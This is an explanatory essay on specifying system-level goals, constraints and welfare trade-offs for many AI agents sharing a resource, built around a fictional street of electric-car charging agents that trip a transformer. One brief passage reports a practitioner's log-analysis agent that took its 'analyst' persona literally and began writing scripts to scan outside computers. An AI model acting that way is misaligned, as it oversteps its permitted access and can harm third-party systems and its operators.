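# Specifying goals and assessing impacts when many AI agents share a larger system

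## What has to be specified when many AI agents share a system?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. In a hospital, a market or a power grid, several agents may act at once, and the outcome depends on how they affect one another and the people and rules around them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, and argued that making each agent faithful to the person it serves does not prevent conflict when those people want different things. So someone has to specify what the whole system should achieve and what it must never do, and find a way to judge its effects on people. Systems engineering, welfare economics and theories of responsibility had methods for such problems well before language models existed.

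### Agents, principals and operators

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent works out its steps while it runs. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, identify an agent by a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. An assistant booking a dentist for a patient follows this loop when it picks a slot, finds that it has gone, and tries another day. A chatbot that only lists dentists' phone numbers has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues would not count it as an agent.

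The patient in this case is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The operator is the company that deploys and runs the assistant. One person can be both, like a plumber who sets up an agent on a laptop to chase unpaid invoices.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another's results. Two booking assistants trying to reserve the same Tuesday slot form such a system, even if neither has any record of the other. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary for Australian businesses, uses a narrower definition, in which the agents work on connected tasks. The wider definition suits shared resources better, because agents sharing a resource can cause problems without ever exchanging a message.

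A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. A supermarket's self-checkout is one, because whether a seventeen-year-old leaves with a bottle of wine depends on the machine, the attendant, the shop's policy and the licensing law.

### A street of 100 electric cars

This example and its numbers are fictional. A street has 100 households, each with an electric car and a charging agent. Every agent has the same instruction to have its car ready by 7 a.m. at the lowest cost. It reads its owner's calendar, estimates how much energy the next day's driving will take, and schedules the charging. One night, every car needs 14 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which a 7-kilowatt (kW) charger delivers in two hours.

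The grid company also runs an agent, which publishes hourly prices each evening. Tonight's prices are 10 cents per kWh from 2 to 4 a.m. and 12 cents in every other hour between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. A single transformer, which lowers the voltage for the street, supplies all the homes and can carry 400 kW. Fridges, heating and other household loads use 100 kW of that all night. After two hours of overload, a protective switch cuts off power to the street. One resident sleeps on a ventilator with a battery that lasts an hour.

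All 100 agents choose to charge from 2 to 4 a.m., which keeps the load at 800 kW, double the limit. At 4 a.m. the cars are full, and the switch opens and cuts power to the street. Every agent has met its goal, because each household has paid 1.40 euros, the least possible, and each car is ready three hours early. The ventilator's battery runs out at 5, and the street has no power until a repair crew arrives at 6.

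The street had enough capacity to charge all 100 cars. With 300 kW to spare, 42 cars can charge at a time, so 42 could charge from midnight to 2, another 42 from 2 to 4, and the last 16 after that. This schedule costs the street 16.24 euros more in total, or 28 cents for each of the 58 cars that charge outside the cheap hours. The blackout also didn't require clever agents, since a hundred timers would have caused it too.

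Drivers in Alberta produced a milder version of it. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, ran a field experiment with 202 electric cars. Real streets there had too few electric cars, so the researchers put the cars in groups of ten and calculated the load as if each group shared a transformer. Owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours. Their peak overloads shrank by about 70% from before the experiment, but their off-peak overloads grew by 133%. When central software chose the charging times for another 70 cars, peak overloads shrank by 66% and off-peak overloads did not change significantly.

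In this experiment, an overload means that the calculated load exceeded an assigned limit, and no one lost power. Real transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods. The results are therefore good evidence that a common price makes cars charge together, but weaker evidence that a street would lose power.

### Goals, constraints and impacts

A local goal is what a principal or operator tells or rewards one agent to achieve. The 100 instructions on the street have the same wording but set 100 different goals, since each concerns a different car. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish symmetric objectives from identical ones for agents in general. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric objectives. Their objectives would be identical only if both ranked every outcome alike, as members of a team might.

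The system-level goal is the result somebody wants from the whole system. On the street, it might be that all cars are ready and all homes have power, for the least total cost. No agent there has that goal. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn that good behaviour by the parts need not produce a good effect overall, so an assessor has to judge the effects of the whole system. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that arises from interaction and cannot be deduced from the single components. Under a strict reading, this definition hardly covers the blackout, because anyone who had all 100 instructions and knew the transformer's limit could predict it by multiplication. It is more useful in practice to read the definition loosely and count as emergent any behaviour that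 a study of any one agent alone would not reveal.

A constraint rules out a state or an action, however well it serves a goal. Suppose the designer of the street's charging replaces the 400 kW limit with a penalty of 10 euros per blackout, added to the street's bill. The blackout schedule then costs 150 euros and the safe one 156.24, so a planner that minimises cost will choose the blackout every night. A higher penalty would fix this case, but somebody would have to get the figure right. The 400 kW constraint excludes the blackout schedule whatever it costs. Because the limit applies to a total, no household agent can check it from its own charging alone.

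An impact is a change in someone's situation, compared with what would have happened otherwise. For example, the resident on the ventilator goes an hour without it. None of the 100 instructions mentions this person, and nothing else does unless somebody wrote in a constraint. The comparison is the hardest part to establish, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. In the Alberta experiment, a control group of 62 cars whose owners received no reward provided the comparison. On the fictional street, the household saved 28 cents compared with charging at another hour of the night. A comparison with the old habit of plugging in at 6 p.m. could give a different figure.

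### Where the system ends

Whether the night went well depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system. It was a success for the one household, which fully charged its car for 1.40 euros, but a failure for the street as a whole. The assessor also has to choose a time period. Frequent overloading shortens a transformer's life, as Bailey and colleagues note, and an assessment of a single night will miss that.

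*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system over which a criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. For example, some American courts use a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Its makers may guarantee that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in treatment stays below some percentage. But judges decide whom to release, and they follow the scores only some of the time. If they depart from the scores more often for one group than another, racial disparity in who is detained may exceed the guaranteed limit even when the scores themselves meet it.

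A wider boundary can also make impacts look smaller. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated a local grid of 100 households, half of them with a car that charges according to hourly wholesale prices. If the simulation treats prices as fixed, the local peak rises by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use. Hirth then widened the boundary to the whole German market. Millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour raise the price of that hour, so charging spreads over the night and the local peak rises by only 5%. Of the 38 earlier simulation studies in Hirth's review, 34 treated prices as fixed.

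Hirth's result appears to conflict with Bailey and colleagues, who expected hourly prices to make the bunching worse by narrowing the set of cheap hours. Both may be right at the scale they studied, because seventy cars in a trial are too few to move a wholesale price, while a national fleet does move it. Hirth's result also assumes that electricity retailers anticipate how their customers will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so. The result depends, too, on cars being spread evenly across the country. When only a quarter of local grids have them, peaks rise by about three quarters, and when only one grid has them, the simulation reproduces the fixed-price result. The fictional street, with a car at every house, is closest to the single-grid case, which is why its prices do not change when the cars respond.

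A specification should state the boundary next to the goal, because a goal such as "no overload" can be met in the average German grid but not in a suburb full of electric cars.

### Three settings

A designer's options here depend on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance one can assume between the agents. These tiers correspond roughly to three settings that recur in the research.

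In the first setting, one operator runs a team of agents, such as an insurer with a chain of agents that process claims. The designer can rewrite any agent's instructions, read the logs and shut the whole thing down. In the street example, the grid company would run all 100 chargers, much as central software did for one group in Alberta. Even there, owners could override the software by pressing a button to charge at once, which they did in 44 of 5,743 charging sessions. A designer with full authority may also not know where the system's boundary lies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as one of the open problems for this setting, because the agents and the links between them may change once the system is in use.

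The second setting has agents of different people sharing a resource. Here the designer has authority over the resource and can set its prices, access rules and limits, but cannot touch the agents' goals. The fictional street is of this kind. The grid company may publish other prices or change the terms of connection, while the instruction "lowest cost" belongs to the households. Reid and colleagues assume that the organisations in their matching tier have agreed on a set of rules, and trace its new failures to misaligned incentives. A street may share a transformer for years without any agreement about cars, so the match is loose. (Systems engineers have a finer classification for wholes whose parts have independent owners, which matters when goals have to pass from the whole to the parts.)

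The third setting is an open population, where agents come and go and no central authority admits them. Solomon gives the example of a purchasing agent that searches websites for the best price on materials. It may meet sales agents, pricing bots or something malicious, and it can't verify who is behind them. The designer controls only that one agent and what it may access. The only other controls are public standards, law and whatever the participants build together. Markets are often used as the example of this setting, but a market with admitted members and a rulebook, such as an electricity exchange, belongs to the second.

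### Whether the whole can be an agent

So far only the single agents have had goals and made plans. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a collection of agents, people and tools can have agency of its own. They use a deliberately thin notion, functional agency, which looks at what a system does and leaves consciousness aside. A system has it under three conditions:

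1. It generates actions, using information from its environment, in the direction of some objective.
2. It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. When that relation changes, it adapts its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

All three come in degrees. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt, so it does not qualify. A self-driving car models how steering and braking affect its position and adjusts to road conditions. A human can also imagine what would have happened after a different choice, and can abandon a strategy. The objective itself may come from outside, since functional agency concerns only the freedom to choose how to pursue it.

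Miehling and colleagues' main claim is that a system can score high on these conditions even when its parts score low. In their simplest case, one of two agents splits up a task and hands a piece to the other. Each agent can choose only how to pursue its goal, yet the pair now contains a goal that no human wrote. As the chain of handovers gets longer, the original instruction has less influence on what happens at the end.

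This position paper reports no experiments. The mechanisms it offers for collective agency come largely from psychology and neuroscience. For example, people calibrate their confidence against that of a group. Miehling and colleagues say agent systems could develop collective agency through such mechanisms, but that none of this is automatic.

The definition is still useful as a test. If the street's objective is to keep the power on, the street fails the third condition, because the charging schedules would not change if the grid company fitted a transformer half the size. It also fails the second, because nothing on the street represents the link between charging and the switch. The blackout therefore comes from interaction among agents that do not form a collective agent. If the grid company's agent instead forecast the load, offered staggered starting times that the households' agents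 accepted, and revised those times when the capacity changed, the street would meet all three conditions for that objective, even though the household agents would be no more sophisticated than before.

Miehling and colleagues also discuss the gaps that any specification leaves, since no user can say in advance what counts as safe in every contingency. Economists faced the same problem with contracts, and one answer was residual control rights, which settle who decides in cases the contract doesn't cover. Applied to agents, the proposal lets them make fast, routine decisions with limited risk and reserves new value judgements and irreversible risks for people. Agents would therefore have made every charging decision on the street, since each was routine. Miehling and colleagues raise but don't solve the problem that many low-risk automated decisions may add up to a large risk.

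## Whose goals count, and how are they combined?

Every agent on the fictional street served its own household, and none had been asked to serve the street as a whole. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, here the household, even if that harms other people. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, the costs or benefits of an action that fall on others rather than on whoever takes it.

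In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it also makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

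Harm to others does not always count as a failure. When one company's AI system wins customers from a rival, the rival loses money, but most societies allow competition. Korinek and Balwit therefore call such a system socially aligned as long as it obeys the law and the competition benefits consumers.

Many directly aligned agents can produce a bad result together because they all ignore the same harms. On the street, each agent took 28 cents into account and ignored the transformer. Charging each household for the harm its own agent does would not solve the problem, because no single household caused the blackout. Without any one of the cars, the load that night would have been 793 kW instead of 800, still almost double the limit. Korinek and Balwit expect a perfectly altruistic operator to achieve social alignment, which is plausible for one system acting alone. A hundred altruists on this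 street would still need to know what the other 99 were doing. They would also have to agree on what a good night for the street is, and some plans suit some households better than others.

### Sum, minimum and product

A welfare function combines the results for each person into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose the grid company has three charging plans for three households and has scored how much each plan is worth to each household, where 0 is the value of no charging. These numbers are invented too.

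| Plan | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 168 |

Plan A has the highest sum, plan B the highest minimum and plan C the highest product. Ranking by the sum is the utilitarian rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Ranking by the minimum, or maximin, follows John Rawls, and ranking by the product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. All three rules use the same nine numbers, and choosing between them is a value judgement about how much the worse-off may lose so that others can gain.

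The formulas also differ in the comparisons between people that they require, as Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) explain for engineers in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*. The sum makes sense only if a point gained by one household is worth as much as a point gained by another. The minimum requires knowing only who is worse off. The product requires neither comparison, but it needs a fixed benchmark from which to measure everyone's gains.

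Suppose household 3 in the table had been using a different scale, and its scores should all be ten times higher. Plan B now has the highest sum (60) and plan A the highest minimum (9), so the winner changes under both formulas. Plan C still has the highest product, because all three products have grown tenfold. Now suppose the company instead moves the benchmark, adding 10 to every score in the original table as though it had measured from a worse starting point. The plans with the highest sum and the highest minimum stay the same, but plan A now has the highest product, with 4,180 against 3,978 for plan C.

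*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three formulas to homes that sell solar power when the wires cannot carry all of it. The grid operator can minimise the total amount it turns away (the sum), keep the largest cut to any home as small as possible (the minimum), or maximise the product of the amounts it accepts, which ensures that no home is shut out completely. Hall and colleagues consider the sum defensible if all the homes have identical panels and the same tariff. They recommend the product if a cut hurts some homes more than others and the operator cannot verify by how much.

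Engineers often use the sum simply because it is intuitive and easy to compute. Shilov and colleagues cite cases where this had unintended results, such as very long waits for ride-hailing in remote areas. Economists also use a sum when they measure surplus, adding up euros regardless of who receives them.

Knowing which comparisons are possible narrows the choice of formula, but a designer who can compare everything still has to make a value judgement about how much equality matters. Shilov and colleagues accept that the level of comparison can also be a deliberate decision, guided by politics and public sentiment. Minimising an index of inequality does not avoid the need for judgement, because it can make everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues compare a plan that costs two people 1 and 2 with a plan that costs them 3 each. Minimising the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, selects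 the second plan.

### Arrow's theorem

These formulas all need numbers. If the grid company knows only how each household ranks the plans, it faces a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The modern version, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), concerns any procedure that takes a ranking from each of a finite number of people and produces one ranking for the group. It has five conditions:

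1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
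5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends, as far as preferences go, only on how each person ranks x against y.

If there are more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the second condition. If three households rank the plans ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Awarding points for each place on a list always yields a ranking, but it fails the fifth. A voter who likes A best and B second can lift A above B in the result by moving B to the bottom of the list, even though they preferred A to B all along.

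Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every set of preferences people might have, but procedures can still work in narrower cases. Suppose an odd number of households vote on the size of a new transformer, and each has a favourite size and likes the others less the further they are from it. Majority voting then never produces a cycle.

Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength doesn't remove the impossibility if each household's scores are on a private scale. The impossibility disappears once the scores are comparable between people, and both the sum and the minimum then satisfy the counterparts of all five conditions. The product avoids it by relaxing independence, since the ranking can depend on the benchmark. So the theorem is no objection to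 adding up the scores in the table, provided the grid company can defend its claim that a point means the same in every household.

Where nobody can defend such a claim, Korinek and Balwit propose aligning AI systems with the part of the ranking that nearly everyone accepts. Most people agree that saving lives is good, even if they cannot agree on a complete ranking of everything else. Larger groups will have fewer such points of agreement.

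### Objectives and constraints

Societies often express agreement of this kind as rights, which Korinek and Balwit describe as entitlements that leave people free to differ about the rest. A constraint in a system's specification can serve the same purpose.

A concern belongs in the objective if people would accept a somewhat worse result on it in return for a large enough gain elsewhere. The price of charging and how early the car is ready are both examples. A constraint is better when no gain elsewhere would justify going past a certain point, and the designer can say where that point is. For the home with the ventilator, the constraint could be that the power is never off for longer than the battery lasts. The objective can account for shorter cuts, such as one of ten minutes, which are only a nuisance.

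A penalty that is high enough for one street can be too low on a larger scale. If a planner schedules 100,000 cars and could save each owner 28 cents by letting the ventilator's battery run out, the total savings of 28,000 euros outweigh a penalty of 10,000. Ranking by the minimum instead gives the resident on the ventilator too much weight. As long as this resident is worst off, the slightest improvement for them outranks any benefit to everyone else.

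Korinek and Balwit make a similar distinction in law. They favour taxes when an activity has some value but people do too much of it, and prohibitions when a use of AI is too harmful to allow at all.

Constraints also have problems. When a storm brings down the power line, every plan breaks the constraint, and the planner then needs a second rule, such as reconnecting this home first. No grid can guarantee power, so a workable constraint has to allow some small probability of failure, and choosing that probability again means weighing safety against money. But people can make that choice once and in public, whereas a planner that uses a penalty makes the trade-off every night.

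### Disagreements that optimisation cannot settle

Someone has to decide which concerns become constraints and how much weight to give the rest. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle this. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where more data helps because the system has yet to learn something about what people want, from normative indeterminacy, where more data does not help because there is no prior standard or consensus to learn.

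The charging agents, for example, read their owners' calendars. Some residents may find this a fair exchange for cheap charging, while others don't want a car charger to have access to their doctor's appointments. Longer observation would show how strongly each resident feels, but not how to weigh privacy against spare capacity, and it would intrude further on the residents who object.

Dobbe and colleagues describe such cases using the philosopher Ruth Chang's concept of parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang had a single person's choices in mind. When the people affected have different interests and unequal power, the choice becomes political. An optimiser needs a common scale before it can start, but the residents disagree about putting privacy and capacity on a common scale.

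Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people ways to dissent at every stage, from the first statement of the problem to the running system. People should be able to leave the system or change it by speaking up, and if they cannot agree, developers should still have the option of not building it. The argument is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues do not test whether giving people these ways to dissent leads to better systems.

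An engineer could reply that the cars have to charge at some hour, so any system makes a trade-off whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose a designer picks plan C from the table by instinct. If this choice amounts to a weighted sum in which households 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, plan C ranks first only when household 3 has a weight between 2 and 2.5. Household 1 may want to know why household 3 counts at least twice as much. Hall and colleagues therefore advise designers to write the formula, its weights and the comparisons behind it into the specification.

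The reply is correct but incomplete. Dobbe and colleagues would accept part of it, since they also ask developers to account for their assumptions. But a written weight may still be wrong, and writing it down does not give the designer the authority to set it. The reply also omits the option of not deploying the system. On the street, that would mean going back to plugging in at 6 p.m., which also involves a trade-off. The best reason to state the weight is that residents can then object to it.

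### Searching for rules that raise a score

Once somebody has stated a score, software can look for ways to raise it. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this on a small simulated society. They did not reward agents individually, which raises problems of its own. They gave all the agents one written set of rules, which they call a constitution, and searched for the rules with the highest score:

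S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average completion of two building projects. V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C measures how often agents attack or steal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Six language-model agents, in two teams of three, move around a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns and see only the squares next to them. One team needs 150 units of wood, the other 120 of stone and 30 gems. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so harming a rival can help an agent survive. In the search for rules, a language model repeatedly rewrote them after seeing their scores. The search ran for 30 rounds on three populations of rules, which exchanged their best candidates every five rounds.

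Kumar and colleagues ran the winning rules and three other sets ten times each:

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard, protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

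The search produced seven rules in strict order of priority. The first is to deposit any resource the team needs immediately. Agents following these rules spent 0.9% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with 62.2% for agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest. The latter often announced their plans while still holding wood they could have deposited.

Survival is the same in the last three rows because the overseer eliminates four of the six agents whatever the rules are, which also caps the score at 0.6. Kumar and colleagues present the survival term as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but it is an average over the population, and the worst-off agent dies in every run. They also found that the searched rules still beat the helpful-harmless-honest rules and the sabotage rules under 27 different combinations of weights. We learn little about the weights from this, because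 the searched rules were at least as good on all three measures and would have won with any positive weights. A harder test would need rules that score better on one measure and worse on another.

The comparison with Claude is also uneven. Claude's prompt described the game in detail but did not include the scoring formula, and Claude had one attempt, while the search received feedback on every candidate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the game is small, that the overseer is artificial, and that the rules may not carry over to other settings.

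The productivity figures also don't fit the published rules of the game. With one elimination every ten turns, the agents have 180 turns in total. Each turn allows one action, which gathers at most one unit, so they can gather at most 180 units. Completing 91% of both projects would take about 273. Either the simulation ran on different rules or the paper leaves out part of how it measures productivity. The searched rules may still be the best of the four, but the size of their lead is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

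## How is a goal for the whole turned into goals for each agent?

A designer who has settled on a goal for the street still has to get 100 agents to achieve it. The designer can break the goal into smaller goals and assign each to an agent, arrange agreements between the parties, or change the incentives so that agents pursuing their own goals produce the wanted result. The choice depends mainly on how much authority the designer has.

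### Degrees of authority

Systems engineers use the term system of systems for a whole whose parts have independent owners. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) sets two conditions for it. Each part must be able to do something useful on its own, and its owner must actually run it for the owner's purposes, even while it belongs to the whole. The size of the system and the distance between its parts don't matter. The street is a system of systems, since each charging agent would serve its household just as well if the neighbours had no cars. An insurer's chain of claims agents is not, if an agent that only checks receipts would be useless without the rest.

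Maier sorted systems of systems into three types: directed, collaborative and virtual. Engineers later added a fourth, acknowledged. The definitions now in general use are in SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, a chapter of an online handbook for systems engineers.

| Type | Authority over the parts | A street of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, and the parts normally follow | The grid company runs all 100 chargers |
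| Acknowledged | The whole has objectives, a manager and a budget, but the parts keep their own owners and goals | A street manager negotiates changes with each household |
| Collaborative | The parts agree on a purpose and cooperate more or less voluntarily | A residents' association agrees on charging hours |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | Each agent charges when it suits its household |

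On the night of the blackout, the street was closest to the virtual type, because nobody managed the charging and the households had never agreed on a purpose, although the grid company published prices. Most real systems mix the types, according to SEBoK, and the mix can change over time. For example, the Internet began as a directed system under an American defence research agency and became a collaborative one.

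The type of system limits what a designer can do. In a directed system, the designer can make a part act against its own interest, for example by having one household wait until 4 a.m. for its electricity. Maier considers this unlikely to work in a collaborative system, where the designer has to rely on agreements and incentives. A virtual system has no body that could make an agreement for everyone, so the designer is left with incentives and any standards that people find worth following.

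Designers get into trouble when they overestimate their authority. Maier's example is the International Space Station, which engineers designed as one tightly connected machine although several national agencies were building it. The station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component, and the organisation in charge had little influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all.

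### Refining a goal until one agent can meet it

In requirements engineering, software engineers work out what a system should do. One method, KAOS, dates from the 1990s and arranges goals in a tree, as van Lamsweerde explains in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. An AND-refinement replaces a goal with subgoals that together are enough to achieve it. An OR-refinement lists alternative ways of achieving it. The engineer keeps refining until each remaining goal can be assigned to a single agent. In KAOS, "agent" also covers people and devices, such as a pilot or a sensor.

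Suppose the goal for the street is "no overload, and every car ready by 7 a.m." An AND-refinement splits it into two goals, of which "no overload" is harder to assign. "Every car ready" splits further into 100 goals, one for each household agent, which can read its own car's battery and switch its own charger.

Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, proved that an agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. All five can occur on the street:

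1. The agent cannot observe something that the goal refers to. A household agent has no reading of the street's total load.
2. The agent cannot control something that the goal constrains. It cannot switch off a neighbour's charger.
3. The goal depends on the future, as in "charge exactly what tomorrow's driving will use".
4. Outside events can make the goal impossible. The car may come home at 6.30 a.m. with an empty battery.
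5. The goal has no deadline. An agent that has to charge the car "eventually" can put it off forever without ever having failed.

Each condition suggests repairs. For instance, an autopilot should enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, but it cannot observe the runway. The engineer replaces "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning", then assigns a sensor to send a pulse when the wheels turn, so the autopilot only has to react to the pulse. This assumes that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, which is false if the plane is aquaplaning.

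The overload goal can be fixed in at least two ways. In a slot plan, the grid company's agent assigns two-hour slots so that no more than 42 cars charge at once, and each household agent charges only in its own slot. The load then peaks at 394 kW. Alternatively, a permanent cap of 3 kW on every charger would limit the total load to 400 kW even if all the cars charged at once. Each car would take four hours and 40 minutes to charge, and the agents would not need to communicate.

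The cap costs the street 16 euros more than the blackout schedule, or 16 cents per household. The slots cost about the same in total, but the households outside the cheap hours pay all of it. The cap also wastes capacity on quiet nights. A nurse who gets home at 4 a.m. and leaves at 7 would receive 9 kWh instead of 14, even if no other car were charging. The cap causes this waste because it is stricter than the goal it serves, as is often true of goals that an agent can meet without information about the others.

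In KAOS, a goal assigned to the new software is called a requirement. A goal left to people or the physical world is called an assumption, and the software cannot enforce it. In both plans for the street, one assumption is that fridges, heating and other loads stay at 100 kW.

Van Lamsweerde also describes two tests for requirements. A set of requirements is complete if every goal follows from it together with known facts about the setting. The original 100 instructions are incomplete because "no overload" does not follow from them. A single requirement is relevant if the proof of at least one goal uses it. A charging agent needs to know when its owner will drive and how far, so a requirement to read those details from the calendar is relevant, but a requirement to read the reason for a doctor's appointment is not.

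### Obstacles and dependencies

Goals and assumptions about agents are often "too ideal", as van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) observed in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. In obstacle analysis, the engineer takes each goal at the bottom of the tree and looks for conditions that would make it fail. The next steps are to judge how likely and how serious these conditions are, and to add goals that prevent or tolerate them. (Hazard analysis works from the other end, starting with the losses that people want to avoid.)

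The slot plan depends on every car charging only in its slot, but an owner can override the agent and charge at once. Owners in the Alberta experiment rarely did this. At their rate, a street of 100 cars would have about three overrides every four nights. If 42 cars are already charging, one more raises the load to 401 kW. The grid company's agent could therefore hand out only 40 slots at a time, which leaves room for two overrides and costs the street another 56 cents a night.

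That estimate treats the overrides as independent. A storm warning could lead thirty owners to override their agents on the same evening, and then a reserve of two places would not help. The chargers would have to reduce their power whenever the transformer was full.

Some failures are easier to fix because another agent can take over. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, 2026) models automated vehicles that carry containers around a port. A vehicle that can no longer complete its mission reports this to the fleet above it, which gives the mission to another vehicle. The street can't reassign "car 37 ready by 7" in this way, because only one charger is connected to car 37.

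A different method, i* (pronounced "i star"), starts from the actors and what they need from each other. One actor can depend on another to achieve a goal, carry out a task or supply a resource. The Tropos project set out to use the same models in later stages of development, such as software architecture design. On the street, each household depends on the grid company for electricity. Under the slot plan, the grid company depends on each household agent to stay within its slot. The resident on the ventilator depends on all 100 agents, but none of them depends on the resident. A one-way dependency like this deserves attention because the agents lose nothing by failing the resident.

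### Refinement for language-model agents

These older methods assume that an engineer writes out the agent's reasoning. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) identifies three mismatches between them and agents built on language models. The methods are designed for consistent behaviour, but a language model is probabilistic. They treat obstacles as exceptions, but a list of things the agent must not do needs to be a main part of a language-model agent's specification. They produce specifications for code, but developers configure these agents largely through prompts.

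The first mismatch weakens the logic of the tree. An AND-refinement guarantees the parent goal if every subgoal holds. Suppose each of the 100 agents independently keeps to its slot on 99% of nights. All of them then do so on only 37% of nights. The designer has to decide how many failures the street can absorb, as with the two reserve places. If agents run on the same model, their failures may not be independent.

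Yu and Zhao's own method came out of work on an agent for bank managers. When asked why a region had a completion rate of only 80%, the agent replied with more figures instead of causes. In their method, the designer writes down which questions the agent should cover, which causes it should consider, what data it may use, when it may recommend something and what it must never do. These documents then become the prompt. Yu and Zhao tried the method in one pilot at a commercial bank and leave rigorous evaluation to future work. The method specifies a single agent, so it does not divide a goal among several.

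In practice, many teams don't complete a specification before they build. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. The paper describes a loop, named BARD, in which a team scopes the need, builds an agent, evaluates its behaviour and discovers requirements from what goes wrong. One interviewee's log-analysis agent took its "analyst" persona so literally that it began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The interviewee proposed rewriting the prompt.

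In this loop, requirements start as a description of what the agent should do and become criteria for acceptable behaviour, such as a pass rate on a set of test cases. The prompt is both the requirement and its implementation, so checking the agent against its prompt does not replace separate tests. Not every project uses this loop. For one participant's small, well-defined project, a simple specification written at the start was enough. Cannavale and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts, and their study describes how teams work but does not measure whether the resulting agents are any better.

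Discovering requirements through failure is riskier when many agents share a resource. A team testing one charging agent would see it succeed every night. The missing requirement would only show up when a hundred agents used the same transformer, and the failure might then be a real blackout.

Some requirements can stay out of the prompt. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) uses i* models to find concerns that affect many parts of an agent. For example, a single call to a language model can affect security, cost, reliability and the operator's ability to monitor the agent. Yu proposes writing each concern once, as a separate piece of code that runs before, after or around every such call, and offers 12 reusable patterns for this. One pattern rejects any command not on an approved list. A similar check could stop a charger from running outside the car's slot, whatever the language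 model had decided. Yu's case study analysed about 129,000 lines of code in one open-source framework and found places where such concerns were scattered or missing. This is evidence that the analysis can find gaps, but not that agents built from the patterns behave better.

The wider literature is thin too. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements work made up the smallest share of contributions and testing the largest. Controlled evaluations were common, but less evidence came from real engineering work or from agents in sustained operation.

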